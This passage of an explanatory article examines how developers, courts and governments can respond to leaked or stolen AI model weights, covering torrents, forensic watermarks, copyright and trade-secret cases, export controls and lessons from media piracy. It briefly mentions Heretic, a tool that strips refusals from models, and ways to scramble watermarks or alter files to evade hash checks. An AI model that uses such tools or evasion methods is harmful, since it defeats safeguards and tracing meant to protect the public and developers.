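Taking a model off the biggest sites makes it harder for casual users to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is different. A teenager who might download a harmful model from the first page of search results may not join a Discord group to look for it.

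The Civitai ban probably had some effect of this kind. When the site announced it, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted serious damage to the trade in these images. The 5,000 models found on Hugging Face are only about a tenth of those deleted. But use could have fallen by much less than 90 per cent, because other models may be on sites that nobody checked, and the archivists may have saved the most popular ones first. Nobody seems to have measured the fall in use.

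The files on Civitai were also easy to save because many were small add-ons that change how a larger image model draws a particular person. A volunteer could upload a large batch in an evening, whereas a single copy of Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours to upload at 100 megabits per second.

Legal demands can also work on people who use a known name and want to keep working in public. In May 2026, the project behind Heretic, a program that removes refusals from models, took down its own versions of Meta's Llama models after a notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*. But the program is still available, so its users can make new versions from any copy of Llama. An anonymous uploader also has less reason to comply with such a notice.

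Hosting companies are probably the easiest to influence. Many people can't run a very large model themselves and depend on companies like OctoAI. A company with a business to protect is unlikely to sell access to weights it knows are stolen.

### Do unpopular models disappear?

A torrent works only while somebody is sharing all of its pieces, and people stop sharing when they lose interest, run out of disk space or replace old computers. LibreAGI tries to keep models available by giving members four times the usual credit for sharing a model if theirs is the only live copy. llama.garden, another torrent index, has a button for reporting that nobody is sharing a model any more.

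Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links to open models that "can never be taken down". An illustration on the site shows 1,240 people sharing a model, but the models in its list of popular models have between one and nine sharers each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, had one. If each sharer had a 50 per cent chance of leaving within a year and nobody replaced them, a torrent with one sharer would have a 50 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in that time. With seven sharers, the chance would be less than 1 per cent.

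These counts are a poor guide to a famous leak, though. The models on Pirate Face are still on Hugging Face, and *LibreAGI* reports that all the originals of its models were too on 1 December 2026. Few people bother to share a backup while the official download works. There are also far more copies than sharers. Qwen3.8-27B had seven sharers on Pirate Face, but the same list shows 7.3 million downloads, and some of the people who downloaded it must still have the file.

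A leaked frontier model would attract much more interest than an old hobbyist model, at least until a better model was freely available. By the time people stopped sharing it, it might no longer matter much. Its developer couldn't count on the sharing ending for good, because one person with a saved copy could upload it again.

### Could the police seize the only copy?

A thief who keeps the weights secret may have the only stolen copy. A criminal who wants to sell the model might keep it secret, since a buyer would pay much less for something anyone can download. If investigators found the thief before the sale, they could still recover the weights.

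How quickly the authorities act would make a huge difference. Suppose everyone who has a copy passes on one more each day. One copy becomes about 1,000 in ten days. If the authorities then deleted 900 of them, the number would be back to about 1,000 in just over three days. Seizing the single copy on the first day would stop the spread completely.

To recover a stolen model, the developer would have to notice the theft quickly, which the Fireworks AI breach suggests is hard, and investigators would have to identify the thief and reach every machine the thief had used. A thief can also make a backup in a few hours and hide it elsewhere. Even after a successful raid, the developer couldn't be sure it had recovered every copy, so it would have to keep watching for signs of another.

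There is no well-known case of anyone recovering stolen weights before they spread, but police would have good reason to try if the thief were a criminal in a country that cooperates. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the weights, the only stolen copy might be in a government data centre, where police from the developer's country couldn't seize it.

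## What can tracing and the law do after a leak?

A developer can't recall a model that has spread, but it can try to find out who leaked it and take that person to court. A hidden mark in the weights can show which copy got out. Lawsuits and prosecutions can punish a known leaker and sometimes stop a thief from passing the file on. Legal action does much less against strangers who download the weights later, and almost nothing against a foreign government that keeps the weights secret.

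### How to mark a copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that differs from copy to copy. If a developer gives its model to four hosting companies, it can mark each copy differently, then read the mark in a leaked file to see whose copy it was. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that stores a 128-bit message recording when a copy was made and where, such as the data centre or server.

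The method spreads each bit of the message over many weights. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The developer uses a secret key to choose R weights in one layer and gives each a random sign, plus or minus.
2. To write a 1, it moves each chosen weight slightly in the direction of its sign. To write a 0, it moves each one the opposite way.
3. To read the bit from a leaked file, it multiplies each chosen weight by its sign and adds up the results. A large positive total means 1 and a large negative total means 0.

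The original values of the weights have nothing to do with the random signs, so they mostly cancel out. What remains is noise of about σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. The mark doesn't cancel out. If each weight moved by an amount γ, the mark adds γR to the total. Brown and colleagues chose

**γ = 6σ / √R**

which in this simple form makes the mark six times as large as the noise. With a million chosen weights, each would move by only 0.6 per cent of σ, so the model should work as well as before. Someone without the key wouldn't know which weights to check.

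### Does the mark survive changes to the model?

People often fine-tune leaked models, so Brown and colleagues designed their mark to withstand it. They added spare bits that can correct about seven errors, and they kept the mark out of the direction in which further training on ordinary text would push the weights. Marking a layer took a tenth of a second on one accelerator.

They then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, at learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 100. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message.

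This was a mild test, since repairing a model after the same paper's compression attack took a billion tokens of training, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. Brown and colleagues don't report whether the watermark survives that attack and repair, or even ordinary quantisation. It would probably still be readable after ordinary quantisation, because rounding errors are partly random and tend to cancel out over many weights. The leaked miqu file was quantised, but Mistral did not say whether it had read the watermark from that file.

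Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate removal of the marks. Two people with differently marked copies could compare them, find many of the weights that the marks had changed, and scramble those weights. Averaging the two copies would be even easier and would halve the strength of each mark wherever the copies differed. A thief could also train a new model on the stolen model's outputs, and the new model's weights would not contain the mark.

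### What tracing achieves

A watermark identifies the copy that leaked but not the person who took it. If ten employees can open the marked copy on a server, the developer still has to work out which of them took it, or whether an intruder did. Access logs can help, and the time stored in the mark shows which logs to check.

To trace a leak, the developer also needs a copy of the leaked file. The developer can download a copy if the file is shared as a torrent, but a thief who runs the model privately never has to show anyone the weights. Tracing therefore helps most with public leaks and least with theft by a state.

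The main benefit of watermarks may be deterrence. An employee of a hosting company is less likely to share a model if the copy can be traced to their employer. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 recipients each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights. If watermarks halved that chance, the risk of at least one leak would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. Cutting each recipient's chance by nine-tenths would lower the risk to about 10 per cent. Watermarks could greatly reduce the risk of a leak from a small group of known partners, but a large research programme would probably still leak.

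Even a perfect identification doesn't get the weights back. It tells the developer which partner to stop trusting and whom to sue.

### Does anyone own the copyright in weights?

Copyright is the usual basis for takedown notices, but it may not cover weights. In the United States, it protects only works with a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office had said in a report that January that people can own their creative contributions to AI-generated work, but that prompts alone don't generally give them enough control to count as the author.

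Engineers choose a model's architecture, training data and settings, but nobody writes the weights by hand. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are therefore largely outside copyright, which leaves it unclear whether a developer has anything to license.

A developer could reply that people get copyright in other things machines help to make, such as photographs and compiled code. But a photographer decides what the picture shows, and a compiler translates instructions that somebody wrote. No engineer decides, or could predict, what any particular weight will be.

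The developer might have a stronger copyright claim based on its creative choices in selecting the training data. Copyright can protect an original selection of material, even if other people wrote the material. But the weights don't reproduce the selection in any form a person could recognise.

No US court seems to have decided the question for weights. Henderson and Lemley's view looks stronger the more automatic the training is, but it doesn't apply to everything in a download, because model files usually come with documentation and code that people may have written. A leaker can avoid that part of the problem by sharing only the weights.

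### Why takedown notices work anyway

A company can get a file removed even if its copyright is doubtful. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host can avoid liability for its users' infringement by promptly removing material when it receives a proper notice, and it doesn't have to determine whether the copyright claim is valid. GitHub disabled 403 repositories at Meta's request without a court first deciding whether anyone owned LLaMA's weights.

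The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice. The host then generally has to restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the company that complained sues. To sue over an American work, the company must normally have applied to register it with the Copyright Office, which requires a human author. A company that knowingly makes a false claim in a notice may have to pay damages.

Anonymous leakers rarely benefit from filing a counter-notice, because it must include the uploader's name and address and accept the authority of a court. Someone who had leaked a frontier model would give its developer the evidence it needed by filing one. Takedown notices are therefore likely to keep working on large hosts, even if the copyright claim behind them is weak.

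Licences may also fail to restrict people who download leaked weights. A licence can be a contract, which binds people who agree to it, and it can be permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. The researchers who applied to Meta for LLaMA accepted its terms, so Meta could accuse them of breaking a contract. Someone who got LLaMA from the torrent had no agreement with Meta and, if the weights have no copyright, didn't need its permission either.

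Henderson and Lemley add that US courts sometimes reject contract claims that try to recreate copyright protection under another name. Even Meta's case against one of its own researchers might therefore be less certain than the licence suggests.

### Trade secrets protect weights until they spread

Trade secret law fits closed weights better than copyright does, because a trade secret doesn't need an author. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A developer that kept a register of copies and required two people to approve access would have good evidence of reasonable steps.

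The developer can sue the thief and anyone who took the weights from the thief knowing, or having reason to know, that they were stolen. Suing a company that later hired the thief is harder, because the developer has to show that the company itself misappropriated the weights, and under California law merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. California courts also refuse to assume that an employee who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

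In extraordinary circumstances, a federal judge can order property seized without warning the defendant, to stop a trade secret from spreading. This is the closest thing in trade secret law to recalling a model. A seizure could work if a thief in the United States had the only stolen copy and investigators knew where it was.

Trade secret law would do little once model weights had spread by torrent. Information that is generally known is no longer secret, so the claim against each new downloader weakens as the file circulates. In 2004, a California appeals court applied this reasoning to a program for unlocking DVDs. It overturned an order that barred Andrew Bunner from posting the program, because there was too little evidence that it was still secret when he posted it.

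The first leaker remains liable for destroying the secret. But the damage from a leaked frontier model could run to billions of dollars, and an individual employee could repay very little of it.

### How would a developer prove that a rival used its weights?

Beck Reed Riden warns that it can be very hard to show from the outside whether a rival used stolen code or methods in an AI model. Even the people who build these models don't fully understand how they work. The firm suggests looking for indirect evidence, as a court did in *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019). WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a rival of using its source code. The rival had demonstrated its driving abilities only ten weeks after a WeRide employee left, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them that fast. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the car's roof as WeRide. The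 court ordered a temporary halt.

Stolen weights should be easier to identify than stolen know-how because a copy would probably give the same odd answers as the original. Testers noticed a similar resemblance between miqu's answers and those of Mistral's models. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a judge let the case go ahead partly because the rival's software had the same bugs as Autodesk's.

Similar answers from a rival's model wouldn't prove that anyone took the weights file, because they might also come from distillation. If the judge allowed the case to continue, the developer could ask to inspect the rival's weights for its own watermark. Weights that the rival had trained with a copied method wouldn't contain that watermark.

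### The criminal case against Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution over stolen AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded one of his own. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

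The documents covered the chips, other hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The case was not about model weights, which can be far larger. A one-terabyte model is more than 160,000 times the size of 2,000 pages of plain text, which take up about six megabytes.

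In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade secret convictions. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

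Ding received 12 months in prison, although each trade secret count carried up to ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

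On 19 October, the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had funded it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law against foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. The sanctions stop Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

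The case shows that American prosecutors can convict an insider who stays within their reach. It is less clear whether the conviction would deter other insiders. Ding's first uploads came almost two years before his arrest, and a 12-month sentence may not frighten someone who expects to earn millions from a stolen model. The sanctions can reach investors whom a US court can't, but only after investigators have linked them to a theft.

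### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

On 28 August 2025, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. Its *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, stealing trade secrets, violating California's computer-crime law and committing fraud. xAI said he had taken its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI, denies wrongdoing.

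Five days later, Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) shows how much a court can do when it knows who has the files. Li had three business days to:

- hand over his devices and online accounts, for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's files;
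- return any paper copies;
- list every place where he had stored the company's information.

Lin also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information was gone. He couldn't delete the files himself, because that might have destroyed evidence.

Even this order had limits. FBI agents had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, Beck Reed Riden reports, and his lawyer argued that parts of the order might force him to incriminate himself. Lin gave Li a chance to object on those grounds. The order also depended on Li telling the truth about where he had put the files, because experts can't remove copies from a drive they don't know about.

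Because OpenAI withdrew its job offer and Li never started work there, xAI couldn't easily argue in its separate suit against OpenAI that the company had used whatever he took. Lin dismissed an early version of that suit in February 2026 and ended it for good on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets or knew that he might have, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The suit against Li himself was still open at that point.

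The trade secrets that xAI later listed in its case against OpenAI included source code, training methods and data-centre designs, but not Grok's weights. As with Ding, there is no public evidence that Li took a frontier model.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls can make it illegal to send weights abroad without a government licence. The Biden administration published the first such US rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule did not apply to published weights.

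There were practical as well as political reasons for the exemption. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", because they would try to keep particular people from getting public information. The same problem would arise with a leaked closed model. A licence requirement can stop a law-abiding company from copying its weights to a foreign data centre, but it is unlikely to deter a thief who is already willing to break the law.

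The rule was never really tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

In June 2026, the United States applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips for the first time, according to Lawfare. The order led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

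Khawam, writing in September 2026, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right "chokepoints". A leaked model's file stops being a chokepoint once anyone can download it. Accelerators are still a chokepoint because large models need many of them. Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to models are too, because they have offices, customers and assets that a government can reach. A government can also restrict whatever hasn't leaked, such as the next version of the model.

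China may end up with similar limits. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering AI export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. The draft Beijing published in October exempts technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne.

American licensing rules could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. A rule against publishing weights would raise this problem most directly, while punishing someone for breaking into a company's servers would not raise it, because the offence is the break-in.

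### What should a government do after a theft?

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how the US government would handle several AI emergencies, including a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights. They recommended regular interviews with AI companies' staff, inspectors inside the companies, and a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also recommended a dedicated government unit, written plans with clear triggers, and regular drills. They warned that a leak or theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond, so the government should make sure strong security is in place beforehand.

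No government appears to have published a detailed plan for the theft of a frontier model, but the US has published broader guidance and proposals that are useful for many kinds of incident. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies could share warnings about AI-related threats, and for new AI guidance in the government's instructions for handling cyberattacks.

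Such a plan would have to start by finding out what the thief took. A full set of decrypted weights is an emergency, while an encrypted file without its key may be harmless. Fireworks AI took about a month to confirm that intruders had accessed some customers' weights, so officials would probably have to act before they were sure.

The developer would also have to report the theft quickly. It might hesitate because news of the theft could hurt its share price, bring lawsuits and alert the thief to the investigation. A confidential report to a known official would avoid some of these problems, which is one reason to set up a hotline in advance.

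Officials could then warn the people most at risk, depending on what the model does well. If it is good at finding software flaws, they should warn software makers, banks and power companies. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, companies that sell made-to-order DNA should check their orders more carefully.

The developer's one advantage at this stage is that it still has the original model. It can use it to look for the software flaws that the thief is likely to find, and help others fix them first. Anthropic already does something similar through Project Glasswing. After a theft, it would have to do this within days and for many more organisations, some of which would take months to install the fixes.

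The government could also try to deny the thief computing power. It could give cloud companies the hashes of the stolen files and a description of the model's architecture, and ask them to look for customers running the model. But the thief could get past the hash check by altering the files, or use confidential computing to hide the weights from the cloud company. Unusually large orders for accelerators from new customers might be a better clue.

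Cloud companies don't always know who those customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal never took effect. Even if it had, the reports covered training, so they might have missed someone who only ran a stolen model. A state with its own data centres wouldn't need to rent from an American company. Against that kind of thief, a government would have to rely mainly on sanctions, diplomacy and the threat of retaliation.

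## What is the piracy analogy, and what does the history of piracy show?

The piracy analogy is an argument in five steps:

1. Copying a digital file costs almost nothing.
2. However well the owner protects the file, someone will get a copy that they can share.
3. People want to share such copies, and other people want to have them.
4. Once the copies have spread, nobody can remove them all.
5. Controlling the file is therefore futile, and developers who give their work away will win.

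Copying weights is easy, and a leaked model can't be recalled once enough strangers have downloaded it. It is less clear that someone will always get a copy of a closed model, or that whoever gets one will share it. The other steps also don't fully support the conclusion, because a control that eventually fails may still have been worth having.

### Unix and encryption

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the British security engineer Alec Muffett (2025) expects the protection of weights to become less important as models improve. RAND had expected the opposite in the 2024 study he was replying to. He thinks RAND's recommendations would suit a company's strategy documents or staff records, but calls them "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. His evidence is that owners and governments have already lost control of the Unix operating system's source code,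 cryptography, and copied music and films.

Muffett's main example is Unix, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict legal terms. According to Muffett, people largely ignored the terms and passed copies around for about 20 years. Around 1995, Linux became a credible replacement that did much the same job, and anyone could legally read, change and share its code. Unix vendors began to compete seriously only in the mid-2000s, when it was too late for most of them.

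This is one man's recollection, and it contains no sales figures. It also does more to support the idea that an open rival can beat a closed product than the idea that leaks make control futile. Companies went on selling Unix during the two decades that illicit copies of its code circulated. The harm to those companies came from Linux, whose programmers wrote their own code. The AI counterpart of Linux is an open-weight model trained by another company, not a stolen copy of Claude.

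Muffett's AI example has the same weakness. He points out that less than two years after the LLaMA leak, people were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers. But that model was evidently one that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published on purpose. Open products don't always beat closed ones, either. Linux runs most servers, but Windows, which is closed-source, still runs most desktop computers.

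Muffett mentions cryptography only briefly, but the history is well known. In the early 1990s, Americans needed a government licence to export strong encryption software. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned the pages into computers. In 2000 the US government lifted most of the controls.

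Encryption was much harder to contain than a closed model, because the mathematics was already public and a good programmer in another country could write a new program from a textbook. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model that way, and printing one isn't practical, since Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 500 million pages. Zimmermann also wanted people to have his program, whereas the developer of a closed model tries to keep it private.

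The law may also treat weights differently from encryption. American courts came to treat source code as speech, which made the export rules on encryption harder to defend. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mostly serve as instructions for machines. If he is right, a government could restrict weights more easily than it could restrict encryption.

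### Why copy protection fails

The best-known technical explanation dates from 2002 and comes from four people at Microsoft, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" for any means of sharing digital content, including file-sharing networks, copied CDs and borrowed passwords. They made three assumptions:

1. A fraction of users will have a copyable version of any "widely distributed object", such as a song or a program.
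2. They will copy objects if it is "possible and interesting to do so".
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

If all three are true, copy protection has to be perfect. Suppose a studio sells a million protected discs and only one buyer, an expert, can copy theirs. Once that buyer puts an unprotected copy online, everyone else can get the film without defeating the protection. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post about the paper, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". It happened to DVDs. After programmers worked out how to unscramble the discs, their code spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts.

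But Biddle and colleagues thought the law could hinder file sharing. Napster, the first big music-sharing service, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them. A court ordered it to block copyrighted songs, and as the index shrank, users left. The Gnutella network had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify those users. Biddle and colleagues wrote that if legal pressure broke sharing up into small, isolated groups, even weak copy protection would be highly effective.

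They also thought that films were too large for most people to bother pirating. Most users had 56-kilobit modems, which would have taken about 28 hours to download a 700-megabyte film. Kimi K3 takes slightly longer at 100 megabits per second, so frontier weights are about as hard to download now as films were in 2002. But slow connections held back film piracy for only a few years. A more lasting difference may be that any home computer could play a pirated film, while a frontier model needs far more hardware than most people own.

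### What happened when the authorities closed pirate sites

The German site kino.to linked to films and television episodes, most of which were stored on other companies' servers. Police seized it on 8 June 2011, and courts later sentenced six of its managers to prison. The site had received 79 per cent of visits to pirate streaming sites in Germany, so the case was about as big a success as the authorities could hope for.

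*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) studied the effects by comparing the browsing records of 5,000 people in Germany with those of 15,000 people in France, Italy and the UK, who had hardly visited kino.to.

| Group in Germany | Change in visits to pirate sites after the closure |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | −4.5% |
| People who had used kino.to | −27% |
| People who had never used it | +0.8% |
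| People who had never used it and read news about the closure | +35% |

The figure for the whole sample makes the closure look less effective than it was, because 83 per cent of the people in it had never used kino.to. But even the site's own users cut their visits to pirate sites by only about a quarter. Many moved to a competitor or to kinoX.to, a new site. Over the next six months, kinoX.to and the older site movie2k.to each had about a third of the traffic, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that people switched to watching films legally.

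The increase among news readers came mainly from those who saw articles naming other pirate sites or saying that viewers need not fear prosecution. Most of them probably made few visits to begin with, so a 35 per cent increase may not mean many extra visits. Still, a company that announces a leak might also prompt people to look for the file.

The closure of Megaupload in January 2012 had a clearer benefit. Megaupload stored users' files, including many pirated films, and reportedly accounted for 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared 12 countries where its popularity had varied. In Spain, 17 per cent of internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site in the month before the closure, against less than 2 per cent in the United States. Legal sales rose most in countries like Spain, as would be expected if the closure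 turned pirates into customers. Danaher and Smith estimate that the studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals was 6.5 to 8.5 per cent higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been.

That gain was in a small part of the film business, since digital sales, rentals and subscriptions made up about 7 per cent of global spending on films in 2012. Aguiar and colleagues also cite evidence that films shown in only a few cinemas lost revenue, probably because pirates were no longer recommending them to other people.

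Closing Megaupload may have worked better because it took about 25 petabytes of files offline. Closing kino.to mostly removed links, and another site could link to the same films the next day. Meta had the same problem when GitHub removed a script for downloading LLaMA but the weights stayed online. The comparison between the two shutdowns is rough, however, because Aguiar and colleagues measured visits to pirate sites, while Danaher and Smith measured legal sales.

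Stricter laws have also had some effect. According to research that Aguiar and colleagues summarise, music sales rose by about 25 per cent after France and Sweden introduced such laws, but the effect diminished after six months.

### What is a delay worth?

Even a short delay can be valuable if a product earns most of its money early, as computer games do. Many publishers protect their games with Denuvo, software that makes a game hard to copy until someone "cracks" it by removing the protection. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. He found that neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner than others. He could therefore treat the timing as close to random and estimate how much money an early crack cost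 the publisher.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its first week earns about 20 per cent less than it would have if the protection had held. The loss is about 5 per cent if the crack takes six weeks, and close to zero after 12 weeks. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, delaying the crack from week one to week six would be worth about $7.5 million.

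The figures are only estimates, because Volckmann had to infer sales from Steam reviews and player counts, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains. But publishers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and others use Denuvo when a game comes out and remove it some months later.

So copy protection can pay for itself even if everyone expects it to fail. This undermines the last step of the piracy analogy, which treats a control that eventually fails as worthless. But delay may not be as valuable for AI models. A game publisher loses almost nothing if its game is cracked late, while a dangerous model could still hurt people if it leaked a year after release. The value of delay depends on how much others can do to prepare in the meantime, and how soon similar models would have been available anyway.

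A protection system can also lose its value suddenly. At the end of 2025, pirates found a way to run Denuvo games using a hypervisor, a program that works underneath Windows and can feed false answers to Denuvo's checks. TechSpot reports that the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* lasted only a few hours. By April 2026, HotHardware cited reports that pirates could crack or bypass every single-player Denuvo game except those for virtual reality. To use the new method, players had to turn off some of Windows' security features.

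Denuvo responded on 14 September 2026 by suing an unidentified cracker known as voices38 over 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Denuvo had found the cracker's accounts on Discord, Reddit and Steam but didn't know who owned them. The cracker wrote on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal."

Two weeks later, however, DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the hypervisor bypasses, announced that it was stopping. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reports that the announcement came after Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, asked a court to help identify voices38. The lawsuit seems to have frightened off people Denuvo hadn't sued. The effect may not last, since other pirates now know the method.

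### What streaming and Linux offered

Enforcement made piracy riskier and less convenient, but it didn't give people a better way to get what they wanted. Copy protection sometimes made the legal version worse. In 2002, Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a protected song cost money and came with restrictions that the free pirated copy didn't have. They advised sellers to compete on "convenience and low cost".

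The music industry eventually did this. Apple stopped putting copy protection on the songs it sold in 2009, and subscription services such as Spotify offered millions of songs for a fixed monthly price. Revenue from recorded music had fallen by half in the ten years after Napster appeared, according to Danaher and Smith. Worldwide revenue started growing again in 2015 as streaming spread.

Aguiar and colleagues note that when police closed kino.to, Europeans couldn't yet subscribe to flat-rate video services like Netflix. They speculate that more pirates would have switched to legal films if these had been cheaper and more widely available. Enforcement and legal services may work best together, because a subscription looks like better value when free sites keep disappearing.

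Linux helped programmers in a similar way, since they no longer needed an illicit copy of Unix to study or change an operating system. But AT&T, which owned Unix, earned nothing when people used Linux, whereas record companies get paid when people stream their songs.

Spotify keeps its catalogue on its own servers, charges for access and can close a customer's account, much as OpenAI does with its models. Muffett is right that the music industry failed to control copies of its songs, but it recovered by selling access rather than giving the songs away, so streaming wasn't really a victory for openness. A company that runs a closed AI model also has an advantage over Spotify, because it sends customers only the model's answers, while Spotify has to send the whole song, which a customer can record.

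### How many people have a copy?

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to products that reach "thousands or millions of practically anonymous users". They said military, industrial and personal secrets were "not the focus of this paper", because few people usually have them. The weights of a closed model are an industrial secret. Only the developer and its hosting companies have copies, so their assumption of wide distribution doesn't apply.

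The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people have a copy of the weights. Suppose a company wants to keep that chance below 10 per cent, and each holder acts independently.

| People with a copy | Highest acceptable chance that any one of them leaks it |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 500 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | About 1 in 100 |

An AI company can interview its employees, watch how they use the weights and require a second person's approval, so it can make them more trustworthy than a film studio could make a million anonymous customers.

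But thieves can still steal a file that only one company has. In 2014, hackers broke into Sony Pictures, and several of its unreleased films appeared online. Frontier weights are likely to attract even more capable attackers, and Anthropic itself says no frontier developer can currently stop the most capable ones.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, uses "security doomers" for people who think that AI companies can't stop sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls this a reasonable view and agrees that the task is "super hard", partly because attackers have many ways in and need only one to work. But he thinks that protection is sometimes worth the effort and that weights are a good place to concentrate it. One reason to agree is that a developer can keep the weights in a few places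 while millions of customers use the model, whereas a film studio that sells discs has to give every buyer a copy of the film.

A capable state may therefore get a copy of a closed model, but it is not inevitable that someone will. The problem is still serious, though better security can reduce it.

### Would a thief share the weights?

Someone who shares a pirated film still has the film, and may gain the admiration of other pirates. Piracy can work even if most people don't share. On Gnutella, a small number of enthusiasts supplied nearly everyone else, and if a film has a million buyers, some of them are likely to be enthusiasts of this kind.

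A state that steals a frontier model to get ahead of its rivals has the opposite incentive, since publishing it would help them catch up. Muffett recalls a milder version of this motive among programmers, who hoarded the Unix source code because having it gave them influence.

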